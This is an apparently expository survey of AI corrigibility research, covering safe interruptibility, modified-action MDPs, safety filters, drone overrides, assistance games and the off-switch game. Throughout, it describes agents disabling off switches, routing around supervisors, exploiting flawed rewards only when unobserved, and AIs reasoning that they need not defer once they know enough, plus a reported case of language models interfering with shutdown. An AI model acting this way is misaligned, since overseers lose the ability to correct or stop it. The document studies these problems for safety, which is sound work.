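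The calculation assumes that nothing in the room affects what the human wants, which may be false. Suppose the human gets used to the temperature, so that the preferred temperature moves a twentieth of the way towards the actual one at each step. With the original AI, the room and the human's preference now both drift to 25, where both parties are content and stop adjusting the temperature. The AI's steady heating changed the human's preference, although the AI did not aim to change it, and the original preference for 20 had no effect on the final temperature. Sensitivity to a preference is a useful measure only if the AI has not shaped that preference. Byrnes found the same difficulty in ruling out persuasion.

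### Flint's and Shah's proposals in the room

Flint and Shah each suggested a way to describe an AI that joins a human's system, and the room is a test case for both.

Flint's test is whether adding the AI leaves the human's target set unchanged. The human alone brings the room to 20. Adding the original AI moves the target to 24.17, and adding the AI with the running total moves it to 25, so both fail. The AI that adopts the human's setting passes because the room still reaches 20, and it gets there sooner.

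So far the proposal gives the right answers, but it has three weaknesses. The first is that it checks only one preference at a time, so the AI that copied the setting once will pass until the human's preference changes. Repeating the test for every temperature the human might prefer fixes this, and an AI that passes every time has a sensitivity of 1. The test also detects an error that sensitivity misses. An AI that always kept the room 2 degrees warmer than the human liked would have a sensitivity of 1 but would fail the test.

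The proposal also permits an AI to make things worse. Suppose a persistent human keeps a running total and would reach 20 degrees alone. Adding the original AI leaves the final temperature at 20, so the target set is unchanged if it consists only of temperatures. But the human must now remove 2.5 degrees at every step and has less capacity left to counter a heat wave. Flint's wording allows any change in speed or robustness, even for the worse. He could exclude this AI by requiring an improvement, or by counting the human's effort as part of the configuration.

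The third weakness also appeared in the satellite example. Suppose a draft cools the room by 0.3 degrees a step. The human alone, without a running total, can only hold the room at 17. With the AI that adopts the human's setting, the room settles at 19.5, much closer to the 20 the human wants. If the draft is part of the system, the AI has moved the target from 17 to 19.5 and fails Flint's test. If the draft is a perturbation, the target was always 20, and the AI has helped the system withstand it. The second reading is clearly the sensible one, but it relies on knowing that the human wants 20, which can't be inferred from the behavior of the human and the drafty room together. An AI that took 17 as the target because the room always ended up there would preserve the human's failure to reach 20.

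Shah proposes that an optimizing AI must be robust to changes in any human behavior. The AI with the running total meets this requirement because, given enough power, it returns the temperature to 25 whatever the human prefers and however hard the human pushes. Whether the original AI meets it depends on how wide its target set is. If the set includes every temperature within a degree of 25, the AI withstands a human who prefers 20 but not one who prefers 15, who would bring the room down to 23.33. The AI that adopts the human's setting does not meet the requirement, because the room ends up at whatever temperature the human wants.

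Shah's requirement therefore works as a description of the machines in the resistance argument, but less well as a general definition of a capable AI. The AI that follows the human's setting heats and cools as powerfully as the original, and it would be odd to say that it stopped optimizing when it began to take instructions. It also fits Shah's description of an aligned AI, because it and its user together form an optimizing system for what the user wants.

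The discussion between Shah and Flint suggests a solution. Flint pointed out that an AI must get some information about its target, and Shah replied that he had imagined each task coming with a specification. A designer could then require the AI to withstand changes in human behavior other than changes to the specification. In the room, the specification might be the setting on a dial. If a guest lets in cold air, the AI makes up the lost heat, and if the human turns the dial to 21, the AI brings the room to 21. The AI can be robust to the cold air and still respond to the dial, even if the same person lets in the air and turns the dial.

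This version of the requirement separates the human's actions into those that set the target and those that only disturb the room. The two are easy to tell apart when the human uses a dial, but someone who feels too hot may open a window instead. An AI that reads only the dial will then turn up the heating.

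## Where a learning algorithm puts a human override

The AIs in the room followed fixed rules, but many real systems learn their rules from experience. Overriding a learning system changes what it does at that moment and may also change what it learns to do later. The boundary is therefore part of the system's program, where one line of code determines whether an override counts as something the agent did or as something that happened to it.

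In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. The aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, and many algorithms do this by estimating action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

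After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate a little towards the reward it has just received plus the value of what comes next. Two classic algorithms differ only in how they fill in "what comes next":

Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′

Sarsa moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent takes next

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the best next action whether or not the agent takes it. This difference matters a great deal when a human can step in.

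### Making the interruption part of the agent

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside. The robot then earns nothing, so going out earns it only 0.5 on average. It therefore learns to stay in and sort boxes, which its designers did not intend.

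Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the training data, though simple, is likely to introduce its own bias. In the warehouse, only records from dry days would remain. Armstrong had earlier suggested compensating the agent for each interruption.

Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 proposal changes the agent's behavior instead of its observations. When the operator sends a signal, a second policy temporarily chooses the actions, perhaps making the robot stop or step back from a cliff. To the learning algorithm, the agent appears to have chosen those actions itself. Orseau and Armstrong state that this mechanism belongs to the agent, not the environment, and placing it there keeps the overseer out of the task.

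"Safely Interruptible Agents" calls a learner safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it still learns to act in the way that would be best if it were never interrupted again. The paper proves that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa doesn't, because Sarsa learns the value of what the agent actually does, including when it is interrupted. A small change to Sarsa's update fixes this by replacing the action the agent was forced to take with one drawn from its own policy.

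The proof requires the agent to sometimes ignore the signal early in training, because an agent that always stops at the edge of some region never finds out what lies beyond it. The chance of obeying only has to approach 1 in the long run. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions for Q-learning sets the chance of ignoring a signal at a constant divided by the logarithm of the number of steps. If the constant is 1, the agent still ignores about 7% of signals after a million steps, though a designer can choose a smaller constant.

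### The chosen action and the executed action

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, put this into a more general form. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, specifies the states, the actions, the chance that each action leads to each next state, the rewards and the discount γ. It assumes that whatever action the policy picks is the action that happens. Their modified-action Markov decision process drops this assumption and adds one more ingredient:

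P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π

If nobody interferes, P_A is the probability that π assigns to action a. Otherwise the agent has two policies. Langlois and Everitt call the one it chooses the virtual policy and the one that is executed the empirical policy. Because P_A takes the whole policy as its input, it can describe a supervisor who tests the policy in a simulation, or inspects a neural network's internals, before letting the agent act. It can also describe worn-out motors and other damage.

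Several definitions of the best policy that agree without overrides differ once overrides are introduced. Checking where P_A appears in each definition shows why.

Reward maximization picks the policy with the highest average total reward. Rewards depend on the actions that are executed, so P_A affects every policy's score and the chosen policy takes overrides into account. Evolution strategies work this way, trying variations on a policy and favoring those that score well.

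Q-learning looks for values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the expected value, over next states s′, of the highest Q(s′, a′)

R(s, a) is the reward when a is actually executed, the next state depends on a, and the maximum covers every action, including those a supervisor would block. P_A does not appear, so the solution is the best policy for a world without overrides, even though the agent was often overridden while learning it. Q-learning reaches this solution if every action is executed again and again in every state, which a strict supervisor may prevent.

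Whether Sarsa accounts for overrides depends on where it gets the next action. A virtual version takes it from the chosen policy, so P_A is again absent and the algorithm ignores overrides. This is the same repair Orseau and Armstrong made. An empirical version takes the next action from the executed policy, so its values include all future overrides. But it chooses its current action as if that action were certain to be executed. It can therefore learn to avoid states where overrides occur, but not to disguise its current choice so that the supervisor allows it.

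Empirical Sarsa may also have no policy to converge to. Langlois and Everitt give an example in which a supervisor interferes only if the policy is certain to choose one particular action. That action looks best only while the policy is less than certain to choose it.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had offered a different explanation, that Q-learning ignores overrides because it is off-policy, while Sarsa is on-policy. An off-policy algorithm can learn about one policy while following another. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it is on-policy and also ignores overrides. Whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on which next action its update uses.

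### Two routes past a supervisor

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route for a reward of 10 or a long route for a reward of 8. A supervisor on the short route stops the robot half the time, and a stopped robot gets no reward. Later rewards count in full, so γ is 1.

When the robot reaches the supervisor, it can carry on or stop, and it always chooses to carry on. In 100 trips, the supervisor lets it through 50 times and stops it 50 times. If the designer records each stop in place of the action the robot chose, the log has 50 entries for carrying on, each worth 10, and 50 for stopping, each worth 0. Q-learning passes the higher value back to the fork in the road, so the robot estimates that the short route is worth 10 and takes it. The route earns an average of 5 a trip, but more stops won't lower the estimate.

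Now suppose the designer records the stop as a fact of the environment. The robot chose to carry on each time, so the log has 100 entries for carrying on. Half of them earned a reward of 10 and half earned 0. Carrying on therefore has an average reward of 5, and so does the short route, so the robot goes around the supervisor.

The supervisor does exactly the same thing in both cases. The designer has changed only one word in the record of each stopped trip.

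Empirical Sarsa can still learn to go round the supervisor when it uses the first log, which records a stop as a replaced action. On half the trips, the next action in that log is a stop, so the algorithm passes back an average of 5.

| Method | How the designer records a stop | Value of short route | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Replaced action | 10 | Short |
| Virtual Sarsa | Replaced action | 10 | Short |
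| Empirical Sarsa | Replaced action | 5 | Long |
| Q-learning | Fact of the environment | 5 | Long |
| Reward maximization | Either way | 5 | Long |

Suppose the robot can also press a button that keeps the supervisor away for good, but pressing it reduces its reward by 1, leaving 9 for the short route. A learner that values the supervised route at 5 will press the button, because 9 is more than the 8 it would get from the long route. Q-learning with replaced actions won't press it, because it values the short route at 10 without the button. Neither robot needs a model of the supervisor's intentions.

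The robot that ignores the supervisor earns 5 per trip when it could have earned 8. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on why the supervisor is there.

### Experiments with supervisors and whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested the four methods in small simulated worlds. In one of them, an agent first chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and one time in ten it gets the option it didn't choose. Completing the task honestly earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. If the agent gets the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

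Each algorithm was trained 100 times for ten million steps, and all 100 runs of a given algorithm ended with the same policy. The average rewards in the table follow from the payoffs and the one-in-ten switch.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
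| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent would average 1.8. The evolution strategy scored higher by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw in the reward only outside it, though it needed far more training data than the others. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their terrible scores, because they get caught every time, which reveals that the reward is faulty.

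The researchers also used two worlds that Leike and colleagues had designed. In the first, a robot crosses a warehouse to reach a goal that gives a reward of 50, losing 1 for each step. The shorter path goes through a cell where a supervisor has a 50% chance of stopping the robot for the rest of the run, but the robot can take a longer path and step on a button that disables the off switch. In the second, the agent can drink whisky on the way to its goal. The whisky gives a small reward, but afterwards 90% of the agent's actions are random and mostly lead the wrong way.

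Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky and disabled the off switch. So each algorithm got one world right and the other wrong. In both worlds, something replaces the agent's actions, and an algorithm that ignores the supervisor ignores the whisky for the same reason. (Virtual Sarsa was less steady than the others in the off-switch world. Some runs went back and forth between strategies, probably because of how the researchers had set the learning rate.)

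A designer can get both cases right by logging a different action in each. Q-learning will avoid the whisky if the log holds the action the agent chose before the whisky scrambled it, and it will leave the off switch alone if the log holds the action the supervisor imposed. Somebody has to decide in advance which influences are legitimate, because the algorithm can't work that out.

The designer can't always choose between the two descriptions, at least within the standard model. Langlois and Everitt note that one can redescribe an override as part of the environment only if it depends only on the current state and what the policy would do there. The supervisor with the simulation breaks this condition, because what happens in the real task depends on what the policy would do in a different state.

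Placing an override is more complicated when several agents learn side by side. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives each agent its own interruption scheme, so that people can interrupt one without interrupting the others. But if a supervisor stops one of two robots in a corridor, the stopped robot becomes an obstacle for the second. The override is therefore part of the second robot's environment, even if it counts as the first robot's own action.

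### The same choice in safety filters

Engineers face this question whenever they use a safety filter, a program that replaces a robot's dangerous commands with safe ones. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists four things they can store for training: the command the robot proposed, that command with a penalty for being unsafe, the safe command that was executed, or both the penalized command and the safe one.

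The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the value estimate on the executed command, because otherwise the algorithm credits outcomes to actions that never happened. If a robot arm proposes to swing through a crowd and a safety filter changes this to a gentle reach for the cup, an algorithm trained on the proposed command credits the swing with the reward for the reach. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) gives this misattribution as a reason to learn from executed actions.

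An agent that counts overrides as part of its world learns to avoid them when they reduce its reward, as in the warehouse, but it may learn to rely on them when they rescue it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent can come to depend on its filter and perform badly without it, which is harmless only while the filter stays on.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compared two places for a filter that replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. The filter can be part of the environment, which then protects against an unsafe policy, or it can be the last layer of the policy, which makes the policy itself safe and leaves the environment unchanged. They proved that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same either way.

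The filter's placement does affect learning, however. If a filter caps a car's speed at 50, commands of 60 and 100 both produce 50 and earn the same reward, so the learner can't tell that 60 was nearly right. Markgraf and colleagues call this "action aliasing". When the filter is part of the policy, the algorithm calculates how a slightly different command would change the car's speed. Above 50 the change is zero, so the algorithm can't tell which way to adjust the command. When the filter is part of the environment, the algorithm has to learn the filter's effect from experience, and its rough estimate can still provide some guidance. In their experiments, aliasing did more damage when the filter was part of the policy, though a penalty for straying from safe commands could close the gap or even reverse it.

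In this case, moving the boundary changes how well an agent learns but not what it would ideally learn, because both arrangements count the filter's effects. With Q-learning on the two routes, however, one of the records omits the supervisor's effects, which changes the goal of learning.

### What an ignored override cannot teach

Safe interruptibility suits an overseer whose interventions have nothing to do with the task. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers got the reward right and that the reason for interrupting, rain in their example, is temporary. But people often stop a machine because it is doing the wrong thing. A robot that doesn't learn from overrides will keep choosing the short route after a thousand stops, even if the supervisor is stopping it because the floor is being repaired. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a machine treats a human's wish to stop it as evidence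 about what the human wants.

Penalizing an agent for each override lets it learn from them, but it may learn to avoid overrides by not doing its task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated spacecraft that is learning to land. A supervisor stops it when it descends too fast near the ground. Under an existing method that trains only for avoiding interventions, the craft learned to stay away from the ground altogether, so it was never stopped again but also never landed.

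How much an agent can learn from an intervention depends on when the supervisor intervenes. If an expert intervened at every departure from the best action, only the best policy would avoid all interventions. If the expert intervenes to prevent just one bad action, a great many policies avoid intervention, and most of them are useless. Pronovost and colleagues address this by starting from a policy that encodes some knowledge of the task and penalizing the agent both for interventions and for straying from that policy. With this method, the agent landed its craft and improved on the starting policy across a wide range of supervisors.

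Their agents could avoid a stop only by flying differently. But if an agent can reach the stop button, a penalty for interventions gives it just as much reason to disconnect the button, which is the behavior Orseau and Armstrong set out to prevent.

An agent that ignores interruptions can't prepare for them. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that people switch off at 2 a.m. every night. Its owners would want it to accept the shutdown but also to put down anything fragile beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong suspect that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

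### Agents that can predict the overseer

Q-learning in its simplest form represents a supervisor only through the entries in its table of values. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), an agent that nobody interrupted during training earned 9,967 points in a trial. When a person then pressed the interrupt button 50 times, the score fell to 5,655, but the agent never disabled the button. It had no experience of losing reward through interruptions, and going to the button took effort.

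An agent that plans with a model of the world could foresee the loss before experiencing it. One response is to draw the boundary inside the model. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that plans in an imaginary world where the stop button doesn't work. Even if the agent predicts that someone will press the button, this doesn't change its imagined future, so it has no direct incentive to prevent the press. It may still block the button by accident or for some other reason.

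Orseau and Armstrong also proved a version of their result for an idealized agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. No real machine could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent learner must resist interruption. The agent accepts interruptions because its designers built them into its behavior and it judges its options as if no more interruptions were coming.

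Large language models give less reason for confidence. They learn about off switches from text, even if no one ever interrupts them. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a 2026 finding by Schlatter and colleagues that some models with access to tools interfered with an explicit shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. Developers also usually train these models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and aren't covered by the guarantees for Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible.

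Langlois and Everitt ran one test of REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method. The agent had three actions, which gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but the environment favored whichever action the policy made least likely. Q-learning kept selecting the best action and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to select mostly the worst one and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices between the first two actions and averaged −0.54, so it neither ignored the interference nor adapted successfully.

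Developers can also build shutdown and override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends. This limits the agent's ability to interfere with an override, but the agent can still learn when to expect one.

### Handing control back to a drone

Overrides can also disturb an agent that has finished learning. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, October 2026) studies what happens when a supervisor takes over a drone for a second or two and then gives control back.

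The simulated drone had to cross a flat area 20 meters wide among ten other moving aircraft. It flew at a constant speed and could only steer. It could track at most three aircraft at a time, with delays and gaps in the data, and it saw its destination for half a second before losing sight of it for four seconds. The task therefore required memory, and a policy without it succeeded in only about 10% of flights with just three other aircraft. The baseline was a standard recurrent network, which carries a summary of past observations from step to step.

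Conrad and colleagues trained the baseline and their own designs with the same random interruptions, which eventually occurred in half of the training flights. During an interruption, the network kept proposing commands, but the supervisor's were executed. The researchers left those steps out when updating the policy, so it got neither credit nor blame for commands it hadn't given.

They then ran each test flight twice from the same starting conditions, once with an interruption and once without. They excluded pairs in which a drone crashed during the interruption or within a second and a half of getting control back, since the supervisor might have caused those crashes. In 15% of the remaining pairs, the interrupted baseline drone later crashed but the uninterrupted one did not. In 23%, the interrupted drone failed to complete a mission that the uninterrupted one completed.

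This was partly because the interruption had moved the drone. To find out whether its memory also contributed, the researchers put an interrupted drone's memory into the twin without changing the twin's position. This alone raised the collision rate after handback by 4.6%. The effects of memory and movement can then worsen each other, because a poor command takes the drone somewhere unexpected, and what it observes there goes into its memory.

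One long interruption did more harm than several short ones. In about 30% of pairs, a drone interrupted four times for half a second each failed a mission that its twin completed. With a single two-second interruption, this happened in 48% of pairs. Erasing the drone's memory when control was handed back made collisions more common, since it also erased the drone's information about the traffic.

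At each step, the redesigned networks also received their last proposed command and a signal showing whether a supervisor had replaced it. Across three designs that used this information in different ways, collisions after handback fell from 15% to between 4% and 6%, and failed missions fell from 23% to between 7% and 14%. The best results were reductions of 74% in collisions and 69% in mission failures caused by interruptions, with no loss of performance on uninterrupted flights. When a human operator took over instead of a program, the redesigns cut failures from about 65% to between 21% and 25%, though this test used one operator and 40 flights per design. One of the three designs did little better than the baseline when a supervisor stepped in every time another aircraft came too close.

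A learner that isn't penalized for an override can still perform worse after one, and in this case the remedy was to tell it about the override. This is in tension with keeping interruptions invisible to the agent. An agent needs to know about an override to resume its work properly, but that knowledge could also help it avoid the next one.

The drones had little opportunity to learn to avoid interruptions, because interruptions in training came at random times wherever they flew. Leaving out the overridden steps alone would not have prevented this, because the rewards that followed a drone's earlier choices still included whatever happened under the supervisor, as in empirical Sarsa. If the supervisor in training had stepped in only near other aircraft and had delayed the drone, the drone could have learned to fly where the supervisor left it alone.

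## Human and AI modelled as one team

The learning agents treated an override as something to ignore or avoid. But when people stop a machine, they often know what they wanted it to do and the machine doesn't. Assistance games are mathematical models based on this difference in knowledge. They put a human and a robot on one team with a shared payoff, and only the human knows what determines it.

### One payoff and one coordinator

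*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the model to fix two problems with inverse reinforcement learning, an older method in which a robot watches a person and infers the reward that would explain their behavior. A robot that adopted this reward as its own might see someone making coffee and try to get coffee for itself. The method also assumes that the person acts as if nobody were learning from them, and someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible won't stop to show the robot where the spare coffee is.

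An assistance game starts by randomly drawing the world's state and a parameter, θ, that determines what the human values. The human sees θ, while the robot knows only the probability of each possible θ. At every step, both see the state, choose an action and see what the other did. They then receive the same reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ.

In one example, a human and a robot work as a team to make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If the human thought only of her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth 1.00. But the robot would then infer that she preferred staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth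 50. In the best joint plan, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

One can find such plans by imagining a coordinator who sees everything that both the human and the robot see, but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. The human takes the action listed for her θ, and the coordinator uses it to revise the probabilities it assigns to the values of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this coordinator can match the total reward of any pair of policies in the game. Finding the best pair therefore becomes a planning problem for one decision maker, and the robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ.

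This puts the overseer inside the system in a strict sense. A correction is a message within the team, from the human, who knows θ, to the AI, which doesn't. An older model of assistance, by Alan Fern and colleagues, treated the person as part of the robot's environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person an actor to represent a person's reasons to teach.

The coordinator is a device for calculation, though. Using it directly would mean programming the human as well as the robot, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve these games that doesn't require a perfectly rational human. In its larger test problems, the human still taught and the robot still interpreted her actions as teaching.

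### The off-switch game

The same researchers applied the idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the human. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, by announcing the action and letting the human allow it or press the off switch. In every case, the robot aims to maximize the human's payoff.

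Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0 on average. A human who knows U and never errs will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on average. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. She then allows the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

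0.7 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 6 × e = 2.8 − 4.6e

This is more than 1.0 as long as e is below 0.39. The margin shrinks as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Deferring beats acting if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 0.39 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 3.8 | 0.07 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 | Never |

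A robot that is certain of what the human wants gains nothing by deferring, and it does worse by deferring if there is any chance that the human will press the off switch by mistake. Sometimes people would want the robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

The researchers used a model in which people rarely err when much is at stake, which is less crude than a fixed error rate. The human allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 2, she wrongly stops the good action 12% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 5% of the time, so deferring is worth about 2.38.

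When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer splits into two terms:

incentive = σ² × (how steeply her chance of allowing the action rises with U, on average) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random. The first is what it gains because her choice depends on U. If she ignored U and allowed the action half the time, deferring in the example would be worth only 0.5, which is less than acting is worth.

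Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the team did best when the robot's uncertainty matched its evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty hurt performance more when the robot had more actions to choose from. A robot that is too unsure of everything will defer but can't work out which action to propose.

The robot will bypass even a faultless human if each question lowers the team's reward by more than 1.8, the gain from deferring to her rather than acting. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes separate penalties for the AI's request and the human's review, and the AI in that model asks only when the expected benefit of correction outweighs the two combined.

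### A robot with the wrong model

These results assume that the robot's model of the human's reward is right except for the value of θ. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) worked out what happens when a programmer gets a sign wrong.

In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It gets 2 or 54, so it always takes the risky action. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the resulting score of −50 contributes −2.5 to the average. The other games score at most 2 each, so the average is negative whatever orders the human gives.

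Carey then lets the human order a shutdown before the harm occurs. The faulty robot receives the order but carries on. Its formula rates stopping as the worse choice for either value of θ, so under its model no sensible person would ever give that order. The robot can attribute the order only to the small rate of human error that the model allows.

If programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the human can earn 0.9 on average by telling the robot to take the safe alternative and shutting it down if it disobeys. But a faulty robot that can avoid the place where the switch works will do so. A large reward for shutting down makes the working robots shut down too. A reward exactly equal to the robot's expected loss is as fragile as balancing the two scores of the AI with the goal-changing button, because a small reward on the detour is enough to send the robot around the switch.

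Smitha Milli and colleagues suggested a check for bad models. The robot follows orders for a trial period while testing whether its model predicts them, and if the predictions are poor, it defers to the human from then on. Carey replies that some errors would pass the test. A robot that can't tell shutting down from another action will judge that it has predicted every order correctly.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) later proved that a robot in an assistance game will shut down when it should if several conditions hold, including that the human never asks for a shutdown needlessly and that the robot knows everything the human observes. In 2017, Carey preferred a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work even if the rest of the program was wrong. The robot would also need a reason not to remove the module.

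### Learning enough to stop deferring

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation, because a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide.

Yudkowsky's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. An AI that is unsure of its true goal may defer to people because they know more about that goal. But it would do better to learn what they know and then pursue the goal on its own. Once it has learned all it can, it no longer has a reason to defer, and if it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid being shut down.

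In the earlier example, if the human errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 2.34 to the robot. If the robot instead disables the switch, studies the human and learns for certain whether the action is good, it earns 2.8 minus whatever it loses by finding out. It will prefer this to deferring if the loss is below 0.46, and for a very capable AI the loss might be close to zero.

If the robot's model is right, the human has little reason to object, because the robot serves her wishes more reliably than her own use of the switch would. A problem arises when the true goal is not among those the AI considers possible. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color but doesn't know the color. It might accept shutdown if it thought people would later make plenty of things in the right color.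 But it can also ask them what the color is, and then it no longer needs them.

A designer might try to prevent this by making the AI believe that watching people won't reveal its goal. Yudkowsky points out that this belief would also remove the AI's reason to defer, since the AI defers only if it thinks that what people do reflects the goal.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of both papers on assistance games, replied that the paperclip AI must have started out certain that people wanted paperclips or something very like them, and that no sensible designer would build in that certainty. He also argued that "keep observing" is itself an action people may object to, for example if the robot is blocking a railway line, so the robot should ask about that too. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops inquiring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen before it is certain. He thinks any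 learning rule people now know how to write would leave the AI's goal far from human values when it stops inquiring.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that no evidence would correct. Russell's first reply answers the paperclip example but not Carey's robot, which had the correct probabilities for θ but used them in a faulty formula. His second reply helps only if the robot expects to learn something from the human's objection that it couldn't learn more easily in another way. Neither reply shows that a robot with a flawed formula would let anyone repair it.

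### A helper that knows something the human doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when a robot and a human each have information the other lacks, the robot may bypass the off switch even if it has the right model and its human partner is perfectly rational.

In their example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether it has legacy or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

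| Computer | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user learns nothing from being asked. She refuses on version 1.0, because running the code would lose 1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, because it would gain 2. The pair earns 1 on average.

The user and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user then knows that any question concerns modern code, and she agrees only on version 2.0. The average rises to 1.75, the best the pair can do without talking. The assistant bypasses her in half of all cases so that she can infer the type of code from whether it asks.

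Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer without any loss if the user knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the user knows. But deference can decrease as the user learns more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asked when the user knew only the first digit of the version number, but did better to ask half the time when she knew the whole number. Expanding a limited message channel can also reduce deference. In some games, allowing the assistant one more possible message changes the best plan from always deferring to almost never deferring.

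These plans earn the pair more, but Garber and colleagues count them as a problem because the payoff in the model may leave out things the human cares about, so a plan that maximizes it may not be good for her. A user may also want a say over what happens on her computer, even if asking her lowers the average payoff. The game includes that preference only if somebody writes it into the payoff.

### Ranking deference above the task

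Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes giving an AI five separate scores, which reward it for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects that are hard to reverse, and doing its task. The AI maximizes a weighted sum of these scores. Deference has the largest weight and the task the smallest, and the weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for bypassing the human.

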